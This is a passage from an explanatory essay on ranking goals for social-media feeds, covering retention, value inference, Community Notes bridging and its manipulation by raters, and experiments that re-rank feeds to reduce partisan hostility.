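| 7 | 14.05 | ±0.06 | 13.99 |

The weight of 7 has the highest average but also the widest margin of error, so its lead may reflect the winner's curse. A cautious approach is to compare the lower limits and keep the weight at 5 until there is more data.

Because a dozen weights have too many combinations to test each on a separate group of users, the platform can give each user a random set of weights close to the current ones and use the same records to evaluate many candidate rules for choosing weights. If a candidate rule would choose a user's weights twice as often as the test did, that user's outcome counts double in the estimate for that rule. The estimates become unreliable for rules that favour weights the test rarely tried.

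Once the system has learned to weight each action by its effect on retention, it needs no separate floor on comments or likes. YouTube's Learned Ranking Function also learns how to combine predictions, but it keeps bounds on secondary metrics. Those bounds can protect benefits that a test on viewers misses. For example, comments might keep writers motivated even if they do little to bring readers back.

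Retention also responds slowly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, including staff from 15 platforms. Participants said that the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take around a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving each month, a two-week test shows only about 28% of the final effect. The gain in sessions from Meta's survey about returning might then grow to around 0.1%, though the same delay could also hide a harm.

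The workshop's participants did not think that effects often change direction over time, but they named changes to quality signals as one of the exceptions. Short tests may therefore be a poor way to decide how much weight quality should get.

### Inferring value from several signals

Retention is one way to decide what a click or a like is worth. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) proposes treating value as a hidden quantity that each action measures imperfectly. To work out how the actions relate to value, a platform needs one dependable signal and must already know the probability that the user valued the item given that signal.

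A simplified example with invented numbers shows why one signal can be enough. Suppose users who press "see less" never valued the post, and users who don't press it valued the post half the time. Also suppose that once we know whether a user valued the post, knowing whether they pressed the button doesn't help us predict whether they clicked or liked it.

| Action | Rate when users press "see less" | Rate otherwise | Implied rate for valued posts |
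|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Like | 1% | 8% | 15% |

Half the posts in the "otherwise" column are valued, so the column's 30% click rate is the average of the rates for valued and unvalued posts. Since the rate for unvalued posts is 40%, the rate for valued posts must be 20%. The same reasoning gives a like rate of 15% for valued posts. Likes are therefore 15 times as common on valued posts as on unvalued ones, while clicks are only half as common. On this platform, a click would be evidence that the user did not value the post, and a value model that rewarded clicks would give them a weight with the wrong sign.

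The calculation relies heavily on the dependable signal. If people press "see less" mostly on posts with lurid headlines, the high click rate may reflect the headlines rather than how people respond in general to posts they don't value. The paper describes a fuller version, implemented on Twitter with data from millions of users, and examines qualitatively how well it captured value.

YouTube has tested a related idea live on Shorts, its feed of short videos. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) use one part of a model to predict users' actions from circumstances that have little to do with whether a particular video suits them, such as the video's length and how often the user presses like. A second part explains what remains. Suppose users finish 80% of ten-second videos and 20% of five-minute ones. A ten-second video with an 85% chance of completion is then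 only 5 percentage points above average for its length, while a five-minute video with a 40% chance is 20 points above. Ranking by completion would put the ten-second video first, but ranking by the difference from the average puts the five-minute one first.

The second part describes each viewing with three numbers: how much the user is likely to watch, how actively they will respond, and whether the response will be positive. The ranking leaves out the second number because a strong reaction can be hostile. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula did not distinguish hostile comments from positive ones.

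In a 14-day test, YouTube's main measure of viewers' enjoyment rose by 2.67%, and its guardrail metrics did not change significantly. Chang, Montazer and colleagues do not explain how YouTube measures enjoyment, which makes it hard to judge whether the gain is more than a rise in another proxy. Their model was better than the old one at predicting likes and dislikes but slightly worse at predicting completion, mainly because it did worse on videos under a minute long.

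### When people return against their own wishes

Retention is a proxy too, and a habit that someone would like to break also brings them back. Suppose a platform can choose between two rankings, and that we could see why each user opens the app:

| Ranking | Days a month the user wanted to visit | Days they visited from habit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 18 |

A platform that maximises retention picks B, even though it gives users fewer visits they wanted. The methods for assigning credit would not help, because they all optimise the total. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people came back about two hours sooner after longer sessions. The paper treats this as a step towards retention, but a growing compulsion could produce the same pattern.

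Asking people whether they will return does not fully solve the problem either, because someone trying to give up late-night scrolling might truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing they wouldn't return.

There are still good reasons to prefer retention to clicks. If the thoughtful "system 2" decides whether to open the app, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, retention will fall when a feed wastes people's time, because those with something better to do will leave. The eventual drop in activity in Facebook's two-year holdout fits this account. Sigerson and colleagues cite a notification experiment that fits it too. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they at first spent less time on the app, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group.

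These cases show that optimizing for retention can discourage clickbait and annoyances, which people readily resent. They are weaker evidence that it discourages content people enjoy in the moment and regret later. In the 2018 deactivation experiment, people's well-being rose when they left Facebook, although they had been choosing to return to it. Companies can also raise retention without improving their products. One participant in the 2026 workshop described a team that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

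Retention therefore seems a better target than clicks but a poor one on its own. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that a platform should base any claim about long-term value on preferences that users have expressed, because behaviour alone is too ambiguous. It treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that a design is failing its users. In the example above, a survey asking people whether they were glad they had opened the app would favour ranking A. The institute suggests that outsiders could run regret surveys, which would also stop a platform from choosing the question that suits it.

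## Ranking for agreement, for social goals or by the user's own settings

Surveys and retention models change what a platform measures, but the platform still chooses the measure and scores each post by how one person will react. Other proposals change who or what sets the goal. They could rank a post higher if people who usually disagree approve of it, if it serves a social goal such as reducing hostility between parties, or if the user asked for posts like it.

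### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides of a division approve of. Aviv Ovadya argues for it in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). He says that every ranking rewards some kind of behaviour. Engagement ranking rewards sensational posts and a chronological feed rewards frequent posting, so he wants a ranking that rewards helping opposing sides understand each other.

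Suppose 10% of left-leaning users and 1% of right-leaning users would like one post about immigration, while 5% and 4% respectively would like another. A personalised engagement ranking would show the first post to left-leaning users and the second to right-leaning users. If the groups are equally large, 7% of all users would like the post they see. A simple bridging ranking could instead score each post by its approval in the group that likes it less. It would then show everyone the second post, which 4.5% of users would like.

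Some evidence suggests that broad approval indicates quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those with a uniform one. People engaged less with bullying comments, and the language was more helpful and respectful. Facebook also found that when many different kinds of people reacted negatively to an account's posts, the account's content was usually poor. Using this signal improved answers to the survey question "is this high quality" by more than 2%.

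### How Community Notes measures agreement

The best-known bridging system ranks notes rather than posts. On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. According to *Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the algorithm, a rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The system then predicts each rating with a formula that *Understanding Birdwatch* sets out (Birdwatch was the system's original name):

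rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient the rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for the other terms.

The software estimates all these numbers by matrix factorisation, using the ratings alone, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It penalises a large i more than a large f, so it attributes a rating to viewpoint where it can. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the basic rule for publishing a note is that iₙ must be above 0.4, which sets a minimum for agreement, and fₙ must be between −0.5 and 0.5, which limits partisanship.

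In this invented example, μ is 0.3, every rater is equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and the rater factor is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones. The example ignores the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Note | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average of all ratings | iₙ | fₙ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, average 1.0 | 2, average 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.50 | No |
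| A, with more supporters | 80, average 1.0 | 2, average 0.0 | 0.98 | 0.20 | −0.50 | No |
| B | 5, average 0.8 | 5, average 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Yes |

Notes A and B have the same average rating, but only B has support from both sides. Another 72 left-leaning supporters raise A's average to 0.98 without changing iₙ. An ordinary vote count would put A far ahead of B.

Cunningham and colleagues report that when Twitter's researchers tested the method in 2022, notes with more diverse support scored higher both for helpfulness and for correcting false information. Agreement is still a proxy for accuracy, however. A true note stays hidden if right-leaning raters reject it, and a note can pass with a false claim that both sides believe.

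### Faking agreement

Because the software infers viewpoints from past ratings, an attacker can fake a viewpoint. Suppose two of note A's supporters run accounts that have always rated notes the way right-leaning users do. If both accounts now rate A as helpful, the right-leaning average rises from 0 to 0.5 and iₙ rises to 0.45, so X publishes the note. The two accounts can also suppress note B by rating it unhelpful, which lowers its iₙ to 0.39, just below the threshold.

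Real attacks would be harder than this, but not always much harder. Using past data from X, *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found that attackers could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. That figure doesn't measure how often attackers have done this. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* uses simulations to study the opposite attack, in which a minority of raters deliberately mark down helpful notes.

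Community Notes has a filter that removes raters whose ratings often conflict with the final decisions. An attacker can avoid it by rating honestly most of the time, and the filter might also remove honest people who hold unusual views. X has since added another filter, developed during the work on *Gaming Consensus*, that uses a sample of raters. If the system draws that sample at random, an attacker can't choose to be in it.

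Researchers could find these weaknesses because X publishes its code and ratings. Meta's *Community Notes* page says that Facebook, Instagram and Threads now have notes, and TikTok has a version called Footnotes. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says that Meta has reportedly admitted more than 250,000 contributors and that 80,000 people qualified for TikTok's version at launch. Unlike X, neither company publishes data on contributors, so outsiders can't check how easy their systems are to manipulate.

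### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Bridging systems can work without analyzing the text of posts, while another approach uses a language model to judge what each post says. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposed turning measures from social science directly into ranking goals. For example, a model can score posts on a scale that researchers have already tested for measuring antidemocratic attitudes.

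The experiment mentioned earlier that re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans used this method. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues published it in the journal *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes it in detail. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

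The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Result, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
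|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Increasing and reducing exposure changed feelings in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the effects is uncertain. Both intervals for warmth almost reach zero. A 23% increase in exposure also changed feelings about as much as a 91% reduction, which is odd. Either the amount of hostile content matters little, or the estimates are too imprecise to show how much it matters. The effects on anger and sadness did not last until the survey after the experiment.

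It is also unclear whether showing fewer hostile posts reduces engagement. The preprint reports no significant change in sessions, time spent, likes per post or reposts per post. But according to ScienceBlog, participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they liked a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. In any case, a week is too short to measure retention.

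In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones, and more by replacing them with posts about other topics.

A politician could also game the cut-off of four attitudes by expressing three in every post without losing their place in the feed.

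### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested several goals for much longer. Its organisers invited researchers to propose rankings, selected three with help from expert judges, and chose two more themselves. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings to participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, while a control group of 2,729 people kept their ordinary feeds.

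| Ranking | What it did | Users | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, moral outrage and similar posts | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the parties | 1,391 | Not significant |
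| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | 1,433 | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | 1,444 | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, and the differences between the rankings were too small to say which was best. Together, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. This is within the usual limit of 0.05 for ranking changes, so the experiment fits the earlier evidence better than the paper's title might suggest.

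The result is statistically significant, but only at the 5% level, and the study had ten main outcomes. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would still pass that test 40% of the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The organisers had announced in advance which outcomes they would measure and that they would pool the five rankings, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. They note that their estimate is close to the one from Piccardi and colleagues, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The 2.11 points in the earlier experiment are extra warmth towards the other party. The Challenge reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler towards their own.

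Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Intergroup empathy, news knowledge, well-being and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Even Add News, which was meant to make people better informed, did not significantly increase news knowledge. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mostly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. These rankings added posts from accounts that participants did not follow, and some of the posts contradicted their beliefs.

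Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to bridging as Ovadya describes it, instead reduced time on X. The organisers conclude that not every platform has found the best trade-off between business and society. X, at least, does not seem to have been maximising active time. The extension worked only on desktop browsers, so some of these changes may reflect people switching to or from their phones.

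If a platform used such a ranking for everyone, the effect might be larger, because less polarised people share posts that are less polarising and creators would have a reason to write differently. But creators could also learn which phrases the software scores as compassionate and add them to the same insults.

### An unexpected cost of hiding toxic posts

A ranking can serve its social goal but harm users in another way. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) thought hiding toxic posts might improve or worsen mental health. Their browser extension removed rude and disrespectful posts and comments from Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Among 664 users, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points from the control group's rate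 of 32%.

The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Even a rude post from a friend shows what friends are talking about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. Most of the toxic political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side.

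The sample was small and included only desktop users who agreed to install an extension. But the result is better supported than many surprising findings. Hiding a similar number of random posts did not affect mental health, and the effect was similar during and outside an election campaign. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey.

The Challenge found no effect on well-being, perhaps because its rankings moved many toxic posts down without removing them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts instead of hiding them, or moderating posts from friends more lightly than those from public figures. A mental-health guardrail would have caught the problem if someone had thought to include one.

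A ranking can also reduce the influence of a few users without removing friends' posts. A study on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, tested a "diversified extremity" ranking, which limits how much extreme users shape the feed (Northwestern University, 2026). Compared with engagement ranking, it showed people less toxic political content without making their overall experience worse.

### Settings that few people change

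Experts chose the goals in all of these experiments. Users could instead set their own, but most don't. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, who led the Challenge, says that only 1% or 2% of people use controls over ranking. Twitter researchers put the share of users who turned off the algorithmic feed between 1% and 10%. Easier controls get more use. One platform increased use as much as tenfold, partly by putting the controls on every post.

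The clearest evidence that defaults affect users' choices comes from a 2021 Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case. When people had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

If the two groups were alike, fewer than 1% of people will make the effort to hide like counts and 65% will make the effort to show them. The remaining 34% keep whatever setting they are given, so the default decides for them. The results therefore don't show that 35% wanted the counts hidden.

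Controls also have a limited effect on a platform as a whole because few people use them, although they may still be well worth having for those who do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends both more choice for users and better defaults. Under the second recommendation, whoever sets the default still chooses the goal.

### Asking for a feed in plain language

One reason for low use may be that fixed settings rarely match what people want. A language model could instead accept requests such as "fewer videos about trains" or "something more cheerful". Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe liked the idea but cautioned that people who won't press a button may not write a sentence either, and that the model needs enough information about each item to follow the request.

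Tiziano Piccardi, who led the experiment on hostile posts, has since written that Bluesky and X are moving towards giving people more say in how their feeds are ranked.

A plain-language request doesn't necessarily give users control over the ranking, because the platform decides how much the request counts. Suppose someone asks for less politics, and the model scores each post from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request. A political post has an engagement score of 0.8 and a fit of 0, and a gardening post has an engagement score of 0.6 and a fit of 1. If the platform multiplies fit by a weight of 0.1 and adds it to engagement, the political post still ranks first, with 0.8 against 0.7. With a weight of 0.3, the gardening post ranks first, with 0.9 against 0.8. The platform also has to decide what to do when the same person keeps clicking on politics.

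A questionnaire lets users state their preferences without writing anything. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses people's answers about their values to re-rank their feeds, accounting for conflicts between values. These answers are also a proxy, since people may describe who they would like to be rather than who they are.

WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a study in which researchers from several universities worked with Meta employees to make Facebook feeds respond to volunteers' feedback over several months. The study would be a useful test of whether regular feedback is a better basis for ranking than clicks, but its results do not appear to be public.

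Ovadya objects that individual choice can't solve a collective problem. If a million people choose calmer feeds and everyone else keeps the default, politicians and journalists still have a reason to write divisive posts. Some people would also use their freedom to avoid the other side, as happened in the simulation by Milli and colleagues when feeds were ranked by what people said they wanted. Ovadya would prefer that the public decide together what rankings should reward, an approach he calls "platform democracy". This would make the goal more legitimate, but a majority can also choose a bad proxy.

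### One more term in the score

Platforms can adopt any of these goals without giving up engagement. Facebook has used the diversity of the people who engage with a source as one of its quality signals. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, tells Hendrix that companies add some quality signals but that engagement still dominates the ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says many companies tie employees' performance targets closely to engagement, which gives staff a personal reason to keep it dominant.

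Launch rules push in the same direction. Suppose people spend an average of 30 minutes a day on Facebook and the guardrail margin is 0.5%. The 0.37-minute loss in the Challenge would then be 1.2%, more than twice the margin, so Facebook would reject the new rankings. X, where active time rose, could accept them. Facebook could still launch a weaker version, as it did with posts that users called bad for the world, but this would probably shrink the already small effect on polarisation.

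Independent feeds avoid this test because nobody at a large platform has to approve them. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several team members are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let people on Bluesky and related apps use or create feeds with social goals. But people have to find and choose these feeds, and few change their settings.
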